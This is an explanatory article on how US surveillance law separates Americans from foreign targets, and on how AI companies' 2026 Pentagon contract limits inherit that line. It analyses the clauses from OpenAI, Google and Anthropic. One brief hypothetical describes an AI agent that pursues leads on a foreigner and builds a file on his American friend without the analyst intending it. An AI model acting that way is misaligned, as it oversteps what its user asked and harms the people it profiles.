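# Do limits on AI surveillance that separate Americans from foreigners hold up in practice?

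## What is the line between domestic and foreign surveillance?

US law sets different rules for surveillance of Americans and surveillance of foreigners abroad. The government generally needs a court order specific to that person to wiretap an American for intelligence purposes, but not to collect the messages of a foreigner abroad. Some AI companies have written a similar division into their use restrictions, the policy or contract terms that forbid certain uses of a model. These terms allow US defence and intelligence agencies to use the model on foreign targets but not for surveillance of Americans. Whether such terms can constrain anything depends a good deal on the law behind them, especially how it treats messages between Americans and foreigners.

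Suppose a woman in Ohio, a US citizen, emails a business contact in Istanbul. He is a Turkish citizen whom the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, has chosen as an intelligence target. The NSA may not target her, but it may collect and keep her email as part of his correspondence. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a 2026 booklet from the US intelligence agencies, calls this incidental collection, meaning the collection of communications of people who are not targets.

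### Who is a U.S. person, and what is foreign intelligence?

The legal counterpart of "American" is "U.S. person", which the U.S. Code defines to include citizens and lawful permanent residents wherever they are, companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of citizens or permanent residents as members. A German student in Chicago on a visa is not a U.S. person, but she is still protected because the law also restricts surveillance of anyone inside the country. U.S.-person status and location are separate tests, and only a non-U.S. person outside the United States is foreign on both.

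Agencies direct surveillance at a target by way of a selector. The target, in the definition used by ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), is the person, group or foreign power about whom the government seeks information; the selector is the phone number or email address that the target uses. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

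The purpose must be to obtain foreign intelligence information, which is defined broadly. The term covers information about attacks, sabotage, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and foreign spying, and in 2024 Congress added the international trade in drugs that drive overdose deaths. The term also covers information about a foreign power or territory that relates to national defence, national security or the conduct of foreign affairs, which could plausibly include another government's position in a trade negotiation. Information about a U.S. person must be necessary to one of these ends, while information about anyone else need only relate to one.

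### Three legal regimes

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had long spied without warrants on people in the United States because of their political views. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the act and how it later changed. The act originally required a court order for each target. According to a 2023 House Intelligence Committee report, it left out foreigners abroad largely because it defined "electronic surveillance" around the technology of the 1970s. By the 2000s, many of those foreigners were using American email services, so their messages had to be collected inside the United States, and the government had to seek individual orders for people Congress had never meant to protect. Congress passed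 a temporary statute in 2007 and added Section 702 to FISA in 2008.

Which rules apply therefore depends on who the target is, where the target is, and where the agency does the collecting.

| Target | Target's location | Place of collection | Governing law | Court's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | United States | United States | Traditional FISA (Titles I and III) | Order for each target |
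| U.S. person | Abroad | United States | FISA Section 703 | Order for each target |
| U.S. person | Abroad | Abroad | FISA Section 704 | Order for each target |
| Non-U.S. person | Abroad | United States, through a US provider | FISA Section 702 | Yearly approval of the programme |
| Non-U.S. person | Abroad | Abroad | Executive Order 12333 | None |

Under the U.S. Code, Section 704 applies only where the American has a reasonable expectation of privacy and the police would need a warrant for the same search in the United States. The table omits this condition.

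Executive Order 12333, in the last row, is a presidential order, not a statute. It governs foreign intelligence collection outside FISA, including bulk collection abroad, in which an agency gathers communications without first picking individual targets. Neither traditional FISA nor Section 702 allows bulk collection. FISA's definition of electronic surveillance leaves much to the order. If the NSA taps a cable overseas, the definition does not cover a call with one end in Ohio unless the agency is intentionally targeting a particular, known U.S. person who is in the United States. The NSA could therefore obtain the woman's email under Section 702 if it comes from an American provider, or under the executive order, which has different rules, if the agency picks it up abroad.

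### Section 702 from certification to report

Section 702 has the fullest public record of the three regimes. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign certifications that name the categories of foreign intelligence the agencies want to collect. According to ODNI, the approved categories so far are foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drugs. The certifications come with written procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the communications collected.

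The package goes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the surveillance court), a panel of eleven federal district judges. They check whether it complies with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and they take the agencies' past violations into account. One of the three orders that the court issued on certifications in 2025 was a denial. The judges approve a programme for up to a year, but the agencies choose the individual targets themselves.

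The NSA handles all targeting. For every selector, its analysts must conclude that the user is a non-U.S. person, is reasonably believed to be abroad, and is likely to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence on a certified topic. They put their reasons in writing. Three specially trained analysts review each proposal, according to the agencies' booklet, and the Justice Department later reviews a record of every decision. Section 702 lets the NSA target the man in Istanbul because he probably knows, or will hear, something useful, even if nobody suspects him of anything. Traditional FISA would require probable cause to believe that he was a foreign power or the agent of one.

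The government then serves a directive on his email provider. The provider can contest the directive in court. Otherwise, it must hand over his communications, including messages other people sent him.

At this point the email from Ohio is raw data, officially called "unminimized" information. Nobody has yet determined whether it contains foreign intelligence or whether the agency may keep it for another reason. The NSA passes a small part of what it collects to the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center. Each agency has minimization rules that limit how long it keeps Americans' information, who receives it and whether names appear. But under FISA's definition in the U.S. Code, agencies must minimize what they acquire and retain about Americans only as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows, and they may keep and share evidence of a crime. They must delete unminimized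 data after a set period, but they don't have to discard the woman's email on the day it arrives.

Analysts search this store with queries, which use one or more search terms to retrieve raw data. A query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, and ODNI notes that this standard is the same whether or not the term belongs to a U.S. person. A search on the Ohio woman's email address is a U.S.-person query, which critics call a backdoor search. It needs no warrant but does require extra internal steps. NSA lawyers and compliance staff approve such terms in advance when the search covers the content of messages. FBI staff must write down a justification and get a supervisor or attorney to approve it, and since 2024 they may not search solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. The agencies stress that a query collects nothing new and can retrieve an American's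 communications only if a target took part in them or possesses them. That does limit what a query can retrieve, but it doesn't protect anything the Ohio woman sent to Istanbul, because the target took part in those communications.

If an analyst finds something worth reporting that involves a U.S. person, the report normally masks that person's identity with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person". The report can include the name from the start if readers need it to understand the intelligence, and an official who receives a masked report can ask for the name later.

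### The statutory bans turn on intent and knowledge

Section 702 also contains outright prohibitions. Under the text in the U.S. Code, an agency using this authority may not intentionally:

- target anyone whom it knows at the time to be in the United States;
- target someone abroad when the purpose is to target a particular, known person whom it reasonably believes to be in the United States (lawyers call this reverse targeting);
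- target a U.S. person abroad;
- acquire a message when it knows at the time that the sender and all intended recipients are in the United States;
- acquire a message that refers to a target but is neither to nor from one.

A further clause requires all collection to be consistent with the Fourth Amendment.

The word "intentionally" applies to every item on the list, and two of them also depend on what the agency knew at the time. If the NSA honestly believes an email account belongs to a foreigner in Madrid, but the user turns out to be a Texan on holiday, the agency has not intentionally targeted an American, though it must report the error and may have to undo it. The ban on collecting domestic messages does not cover a message with even one recipient abroad, so it never protected the email to Istanbul.

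All of these bans apply only to acquisition. The minimization and querying procedures govern what an analyst does with a message that the agency already holds. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it added a declaration that Section 702 has always prohibited targeting a U.S. person "for collection of foreign intelligence information". That declaration also concerns only collection, and the Congressional Research Service points out that courts generally do not treat such declarations as enforceable.

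The design has a sensible rationale. An agency cannot know in advance who will write to its target, so a flat ban on acquiring any American's messages would make it very hard to collect from foreigners who deal with Americans at all. Analysts can follow a rule about intent. But once her email is in the database, the woman in Ohio depends on internal procedures and the people who apply them.

### The law has lapsed, but collection continues

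Section 702 has always had an expiry date. The 2024 renewal, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), extended it to April 2026, and two short extensions that spring moved the date to 12 June, as the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* recounts. Congress then let the date pass, and the repeal of all of FISA's Title VII took effect on 12 June 2026, including Sections 703 and 704, which had required court orders for targeting Americans abroad.

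Collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps any existing order, authorisation or directive in force until it expires, and that Title VII still applies to them. Some commentators thought providers might now refuse to cooperate. In a similar situation in 2008, after the temporary 2007 statute expired, the surveillance court held that directives issued before the expiry remained binding.

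The surveillance court's latest opinion and order is dated 17 March 2026, according to a letter that Senator Wyden's office quoted in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order under traditional FISA for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States. In June, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

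Supporters of the programme want to restore it before the new Congress sits. In November they planned to attach an extension to the annual defence bill, Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Opponents want a warrant requirement for searches first. No renewal appears to have passed by 4 December, based on *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary of that date.

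### Why a company's limit inherits this line

If an AI company's contract forbids "domestic surveillance" or "targeting U.S. persons" but leaves those terms undefined or refers to existing law, government lawyers will probably read them as surveillance law does. On that reading, the government lawfully collected the correspondence from Istanbul by surveilling a foreigner, and the contract allows a model to summarise it. The summary will include what the woman in Ohio wrote, and may be mostly about her if she wrote most of the emails. Yet nobody has targeted her in the statutory sense, because targeting means directing collection at someone, and the collection ended before the model received the emails.

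The conditions about intent and knowledge carry over in the same way. A ban on intentional surveillance of Americans does not obviously cover an analysis that turns up an American no one was looking for, or one whose nationality no one had checked.

Borrowing a legal definition also means that a change in the law can change what a company's policy or contract allows. When Congress added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence in 2024, it would have widened any contract that allowed "foreign intelligence" work as the statute defines it. A company can avoid this by writing its own definitions, for instance by forbidding the analysis of an identifiable American's messages wherever they came from.

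## What do the AI companies' limits forbid?

The limits are terms in contracts between the US Department of Defense and the makers of large language models, AI systems trained on text that can search by meaning, summarise and draw inferences. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.) The four most important companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In July 2025 each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. The public record of later work on classified networks consists only of contract passages that OpenAI chose to publish, journalists' reports and one redacted OpenAI contract.

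### Anthropic's two exceptions and the Pentagon's demand

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports lawful foreign intelligence work. According to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company called these "two narrow exceptions" and said that, to its knowledge, they had never affected a government mission.

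The ban on mass surveillance of Americans is narrow. It doesn't cover a search for one woman in Ohio, because that isn't mass surveillance. It arguably also doesn't cover analyzing a Turkish citizen's mailbox that happens to contain her emails, because the target is a foreigner.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This language lets the department use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company's own policy forbids it. Talks with Anthropic then broke down, largely over data that the government buys, which can include location records, search histories and card payments. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use its models on classified material collected under FISA, The Decoder reported in a summary of press accounts. In return, Anthropic wanted a legally binding guarantee that commercial data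 about Americans would stay off-limits, and the Pentagon refused.

FISA material includes correspondence like the emails between Istanbul and Ohio. So Anthropic was apparently willing to accept AI analysis of Americans' messages that the NSA had collected incidentally, but refused to accept analysis of bulk data bought from companies.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused on 26 February, saying in a statement quoted by PBS that the Pentagon's proposed compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". President Trump then ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered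 staff to remove it within 180 days. The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees on 26 February that the company would push for the same limits as Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the next day.

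OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes contract language that allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to restrictions. When the department handles private information for intelligence, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and departmental directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", a ban qualified by the words "as consistent with these authorities". The department also may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws allow it.

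This wording forbade very little, because monitoring that follows any internal procedure is arguably constrained, and the department already had to follow the listed authorities. In March, Axios noted that the phrase "private information" would also have left the department free to use location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers.

After a public backlash, Altman asked the Pentagon to rework the text, and on 2 March OpenAI announced two more sentences. The main one begins "Consistent with applicable laws", including the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA, and forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The other, which begins "For the avoidance of doubt", states that the department understands this limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people,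 including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The new clause is broader than Anthropic's old ban in one respect. It omits the word "mass", so surveillance of a single American could breach it. It also covers purchased data, the issue on which Anthropic's talks had failed.

OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. The company wrote that serving them would require "a new agreement", but Altman, in a post that Axios quoted, said it would require "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds easier to arrange.

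It isn't clear whether the March sentences took effect as published. Axios's sources said nobody had formally signed them yet. The redacted contract that The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, before the change. In September OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement allows no use for "mass domestic surveillance". The March clause had left out the word "mass".

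### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 2026

xAI accepted lawful-use terms for classified work in February, and no separate limit on surveillance in its agreement appears to have become public. Google followed in late April. Its clause is known from a report by The Information, which Reuters relayed in Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). The two sides agree that the system "should not" serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

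"Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's contract, since lawyers normally use "shall" to create a duty. The clause is also ambiguous, because the words about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If they do, the clause permits mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervises it. Google's public statement on the deal had the same ambiguity.

Google also gave up more control than OpenAI. The contract denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", the Washington Examiner reported. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) notes that Google must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the clause "aspirational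 language with no legal restrictions".

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It said the agreements allow "lawful operational use" on classified networks and disclosed almost nothing else about their terms. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for the full texts and for any differences between the companies. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and whether the eight agreements allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

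### The designation, the courts and the NSA

The Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

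On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to a Reuters report in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by a 2018 law on security in federal procurement.

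Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case. His 20 November article, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

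Unless the full court changes the result, the exclusion stands, and other suppliers can see that they may also be excluded if they refuse to allow "any lawful use." The reported holdings concern that penalty and do not cover what counts as surveillance of an American.

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, used Anthropic's models anyway. Two sources said in an April Axios *Scoop* (2026) that it was using Mythos Preview, then the company's most powerful model. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* summarises a May New York Times report that the White House had approved a continuing supply, partly because Mythos could run on the older chips in the agency's classified networks. A contract then nearing completion reportedly left out "any lawful use" and barred the model from processing Americans' data, and the White House wanted to use the contract as a template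 for other companies.

If the clause is as broad as that summary, it is the strictest limit and hard to reconcile with the NSA's work, because a model cannot summarise the mailbox in Istanbul without processing the emails from Ohio. Either the agency would have to remove Americans' messages first, which assumes that it can find them, or the clause has unpublished exceptions.

There is no public evidence that the two sides signed this contract. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). OpenAI does not appear to have announced any agreement to serve the NSA either, so its terms probably still don't cover the agency, which handles all Section 702 targeting.

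### OpenAI's amended clause, phrase by phrase

The March wording is the most detailed limit on surveillance that any of these companies has published. The table below applies each phrase to three ways a military analyst outside the NSA might use a model. "Allowed" means only that the clause does not forbid the use, though another law still might.

| Phrase | Plainly barred | Plainly allowed | Unclear |
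|---|---|---|---|
| "intentionally" | Mapping a named Ohio citizen's contacts because a commander wants to know them | Summarising a Turkish official's mailbox, unaware that an American wrote to him | Sifting a data set for foreign spies, knowing that most people in it are Americans |
| "deliberate" | Setting an alert for every message that a particular American sends | Following a supposed foreigner's phone, and stopping on learning that she is a US citizen | Letting an AI agent pursue every lead on a foreigner, after which it builds a file on his American friend |
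| "consistent with applicable laws" | Reading a citizen's email at home without the court order that FISA requires | Translating a foreign general's intercepted calls | Searching lawfully intercepted messages for a citizen's email address |
| "U.S. persons and nationals" | Tracking a lawful permanent resident in Texas | Tracking a Turkish citizen in Istanbul | Tracking an account whose owner's nationality nobody knows |
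| "personal or identifiable information" | Buying phone-location records to follow a named American | Buying records of cargo-ship movements | Buying location records without names, which software could match to people |
| "surveillance" | Watching an American activist's messages day by day | Sorting American soldiers' travel claims | Profiling an American from emails that an agency already holds |

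"Intentionally" and "deliberate" both concern the user's state of mind. An analyst who searches a large data set for spies knows he will examine thousands of Americans, but he isn't looking for them. The published wording supports two views of this case. Government lawyers would probably treat those Americans as incidental, as they are under Section 702. OpenAI could reply that the clause covers how a model is used, not who is targeted, and that people intend what they know will happen.

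AI agents carry out many steps without further instruction, so an agent could start a file on a foreigner's American friend without the analyst ever deciding to monitor the friend. The monitoring presumably becomes deliberate after the file already exists, when the analyst reads it and asks for more.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" matters more, and it can be read in two ways. It could mean that the ban forbids only what the law already forbids, so a search for a citizen's email address would be acceptable whenever the government's own search rules permit it. Or it could mean only that the ban is compatible with existing law, in which case a search aimed at a citizen would count as deliberate surveillance, and so be banned, even if the law allows it.

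The sentence on purchased data is good evidence for this wider reading. As Warren noted, the department regularly buys large commercial data sets that include Americans' personal data. It evidently considers these purchases lawful, so there would have been no reason to mention them in a clause that prohibited only unlawful conduct. But the sentence explains a limit that begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so a determined lawyer could argue that those words govern purchases too.

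The ambiguity matters little for Section 702 data today, because OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon doesn't cover the NSA or the three other agencies that receive some of the raw data. Resolving it would become urgent if OpenAI and the Pentagon extended the agreement to the NSA. The ambiguity could already matter elsewhere in the Defense Department for communications collected under Executive Order 12333.

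"U.S. persons and nationals" is the clearest phrase. "Nationals" adds people such as those born in American Samoa, who are not citizens at birth. The clause does not cover the German student in Chicago, although FISA protects her. The published text has no default for unidentified people. Treating them as foreign would expose some Americans, while treating them as American would make the model nearly useless on foreign communications. A model might also be unable to tell who is American.

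The word "domestic" could leave Americans abroad unprotected. A US citizen living in Istanbul is a U.S. person, but the government could argue that watching her there is not domestic surveillance. The sentence on deliberate tracking omits "domestic", which helps her, but it too only explains the limit in the sentence before it.

How much purchased data the ban covers could depend on the meaning of "identifiable". A narrow reading would cover only records that already carry a name or number, while a broad one would cover any record that someone could match to a person. Location records can identify people without containing names, because a phone that spends every night at one address usually belongs to someone who lives there. The ban should also cover deliberate tracking through public posts. Posts that anyone can read for free are not "commercially acquired", but the word "including" shows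 that purchased data is just one example.

The largest gap is that the contract does not define "surveillance". If the word has its FISA meaning, which concerns acquiring information, then using a model to read messages the agency already has is not surveillance. In ordinary English, an analyst who uses a model to profile a woman from her emails is surveilling her, no matter when the agency obtained them. The clause also mentions "tracking" and "monitoring", which widen it somewhat, but both suggest something continuous, and summarizing an old mailbox once may be neither. An intelligence agency would mostly want a language model for work on data it has already collected, so the definition could decide whether the clause restricts much at all.

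### Would a change in the law change the contract?

OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", and that any use must therefore meet current standards even if the government later relaxes them.

The published passages support this only in part. They date one directive, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons of 25 January 2023. They cite FISA and the National Security Act by their original years, 1978 and 1947, but Congress has amended both since, so those cannot be the intended versions. "Applicable" laws and directives would most naturally mean those in force when an analyst uses the system. An unpublished passage may freeze the references more clearly.

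A contract tied to the law as it stood in early 2026 would keep FISA's requirement of a court order to target an American abroad, but one that follows current law would lose that requirement once the last orders under the lapsed Title VII expire. The president can also rewrite Executive Order 12333 without Congress, and the Pentagon can revise its own directives. If Congress required a warrant to search for Americans' messages, the contract tied to the older law would not include the new rule, though the department would still have to obey it.

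Much again depends on how "consistent with applicable laws" is read. If the March ban applies independently of the law, deliberate tracking of an American stays forbidden whatever Congress does. If it forbids only what the law forbids, it narrows whenever the law does, unless the freeze holds. The "any lawful use" terms that Google and xAI accepted are simpler, because what the department may do changes with the law.

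### Who should set the limit?

Pentagon officials say they do not want to spy on Americans, but that a private company should not have the final say over how the armed forces use what they buy. Nobody elects the people who draft a company's usage policy, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can rewrite FISA. A supplier that can veto surveillance today might veto a lawful military operation tomorrow, for commercial reasons or because its executives dislike the government in power. One Pentagon official told Axios that OpenAI's added language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

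This argument is persuasive where Congress has legislated in detail and a court reviews the result, as with Section 702. It is much weaker for collection under Executive Order 12333, where the executive branch writes most of the rules it follows.

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It runs the model in its own cloud and doesn't give the department a copy to run on the department's devices. It says it can check compliance with classifiers, programs that flag or block certain uses. Its security-cleared engineers assist the department's staff, and it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. A vague clause matters less if the supplier can see misuse and stop it. To strengthen public oversight, OpenAI also announced in August, in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, that it would help oversight bodies develop the tools and expertise to examine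 government use of AI.

Outsiders cannot verify most of this. The government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of the February contract, and The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. The government also released a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the language. But *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the episode shows that the Pentagon wanted technical safeguards to interfere with its use of the model as little as possible.

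Anthropic argues that the law has not caught up with AI. When people did the analysis, the government could buy records on millions of Americans but could study only a few of them closely. A model could combine location, browsing and payment records into a profile of each person. If every step is lawful, an "any lawful use" term permits the result. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supported the company in court. They told the D.C. Circuit that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI-enabled surveillance, and warned that such tools can chill speech and make discriminatory profiling easier (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

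The Pentagon can fairly answer that Congress should decide when the law is out of date. Anthropic's position also has a gap, because its reported offer on FISA material would have allowed analysis of incidentally collected messages.

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" to mean only searching its databases en masse, which it does not do. Under that definition, an agency could tap an undersea cable to find terrorists, keep data on millions of Americans as incidental, and later search it for a particular citizen, all without calling it mass domestic surveillance. The intelligence agencies' 2026 booklet on Section 702 applies "collecting" to the interception itself, contrary to the essay's claim that officials use the word only for the later search.

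The critics' main point doesn't depend on that claim, and the published wording largely supports it. Neither Google's clause nor OpenAI's clearly prohibits an analyst from using a model to summarise what the woman in Ohio wrote if the government obtained her emails by targeting the man in Istanbul. She has a stronger argument under OpenAI's clause than under Google's if "surveillance" has its ordinary meaning and the analyst set out to learn about her. The reported NSA contract would fully protect her if the parties signed it and its ban on processing Americans' data has no exceptions.

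## How does Americans' data reach agencies that target foreigners?

Agencies that target foreigners almost certainly hold a great deal of Americans' data, which makes a ban on processing it harder to obey. Some comes from the correspondence of Section 702 targets, some from bulk collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, and some from data brokers. The government publishes useful figures on Section 702 but very few on the other two sources.

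### Americans in foreigners' mailboxes

Other people wrote most of what is in anyone's mailbox, so when the NSA collects the email account of a man in Istanbul, it gets messages from his bank and his cousins as well as from a woman in Ohio who writes to him. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says targets may communicate information "to, from, or about U.S. persons", so the data also covers Americans who never wrote to a target, such as the woman's husband if she mentions his illness.

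ODNI estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, up 20 percent from 291,824 in 2024, which was up 9 percent from 268,590 in 2023. The figure was 129,080 in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*, and 89,138 in 2013, the first year for which the government published one. It has risen every year except 2020, and ODNI thinks the pandemic was part of the reason for that exception. A new certification for drug trafficking took effect in April 2025 and may explain some of that year's increase, but ODNI doesn't break the total down by certification.

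These figures only approximate the number of people targeted. The agencies count each phone number or email address as a separate target until they learn that one person uses several, which raises the figure. A target can also be a group or an organisation, which lowers it.

Analysts are supposed to review what they collect and stop collecting from an account that yields no foreign intelligence. This does little to protect Americans' privacy, because a target who writes to Americans may be among the most useful sources of intelligence.

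The FBI receives raw data only on targets relevant to one of its full national security investigations. In 2025 that was about 3 percent of targets, or roughly 10,600, almost the same number as in 2024, so the recent growth in targets has hardly changed how many the FBI receives data on. But the FBI works mainly inside the United States, and its 3 percent probably includes many of the targets with the most American contacts.

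### Why is there no official count of Americans?

Members of Congress have asked for an estimate of how many Americans are affected since at least 2011. In 2012 the NSA's inspector general replied that producing one was beyond his office's capacity, that a larger effort would probably impede the agency's mission, and that the review would itself violate Americans' privacy. In 2017 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that a meaningful count was still not feasible.

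The privacy objection has some merit. An email address doesn't reveal its owner's nationality, so to find out, an analyst might have to open messages that nobody would otherwise have read, or look the person up elsewhere. Doing this for every correspondent of every target would be a large new intrusion.

That objection is much weaker against an estimate based on a sample. Advocates of a count pointed out, in a letter quoted by the national security blog emptywheel, that the NSA had already produced a similar estimate for the surveillance court in 2011. They saw no evidence that the work had impeded any operation. The 2011 task was easier because the NSA had to establish only whether everyone in a conversation was inside the United States, not whether anyone was American. But Congress would learn a lot from even a rough count of messages with one end in the country, and cryptographers have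 proposed ways to produce one without exposing identities.

### What did the partial measurements find?

The 2011 estimate came out of a technical problem. Besides obtaining messages from email providers, the NSA collects some as they cross the internet's main cables, which it calls upstream collection. Messages there sometimes travel in bundles, as when a webmail service sends a user's whole inbox page at once. According to a 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, quoted by Techdirt, the NSA took the entire bundle if one message was to, from or about a target's selector and one end of the transmission was foreign. The other messages might have nothing to do with the target, and some were between people who were all in the United States.

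The surveillance court wanted to know how many wholly domestic communications the NSA was collecting, so NSA staff reviewed by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the more than 13.25 million transmissions collected upstream over six months. In October 2011, Judge John Bates concluded that the NSA was acquiring as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year. He ruled that the agency's rules for handling bundled communications violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and approved stricter rules the following month.

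The court said the NSA was then collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, so the wholly domestic ones were at most about 0.02 percent. That is somewhat reassuring, but the review left out the much more common case of messages with one end in the United States, such as the Ohio woman's emails to Istanbul.

The figure is also out of date. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target's selector, a practice that had brought in many of the unrelated bundles. It stopped partly because it was collecting so much of Americans' data, according to *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a critical essay in Just Security.

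The best evidence on ordinary incidental collection comes from a leak by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. He gave the Washington Post about 160,000 email and instant-message conversations and 7,900 documents that the NSA had intercepted from more than 11,000 online accounts between 2009 and 2012. Barton Gellman, Julie Tate and Ashkan Soltani analyzed them in *In NSA-intercepted data, those not targeted far outnumber the foreigners who are* (2014). Nine in ten of the account holders were not targets. Nearly half of the files contained names, email addresses or other details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans or US residents. NSA analysts had masked more than 65,000 of these references, but the reporters found nearly 900 other email addresses that the analysts had not masked and that they could link strongly to Americans.

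The cache contains only what Snowden could reach and chose to take, so it is not a random sample, and the NSA's other files may look quite different. One American name is enough to place a long file in the half that contains such names, so the results do not mean that half the account holders were American. If the ratio of nine bystanders to each target held for the whole programme today, 349,823 targets would imply about 3.5 million accounts, of every nationality. The cache is weak evidence for a number that precise, but much better evidence that bystanders can easily outnumber targets and that Americans often appear in the files.

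The masked references also indicate that NSA analysts judged, tens of thousands of times, that somebody in a message was American. The agency therefore makes these judgements in its regular work, at least for messages that someone reads, and could presumably count them.

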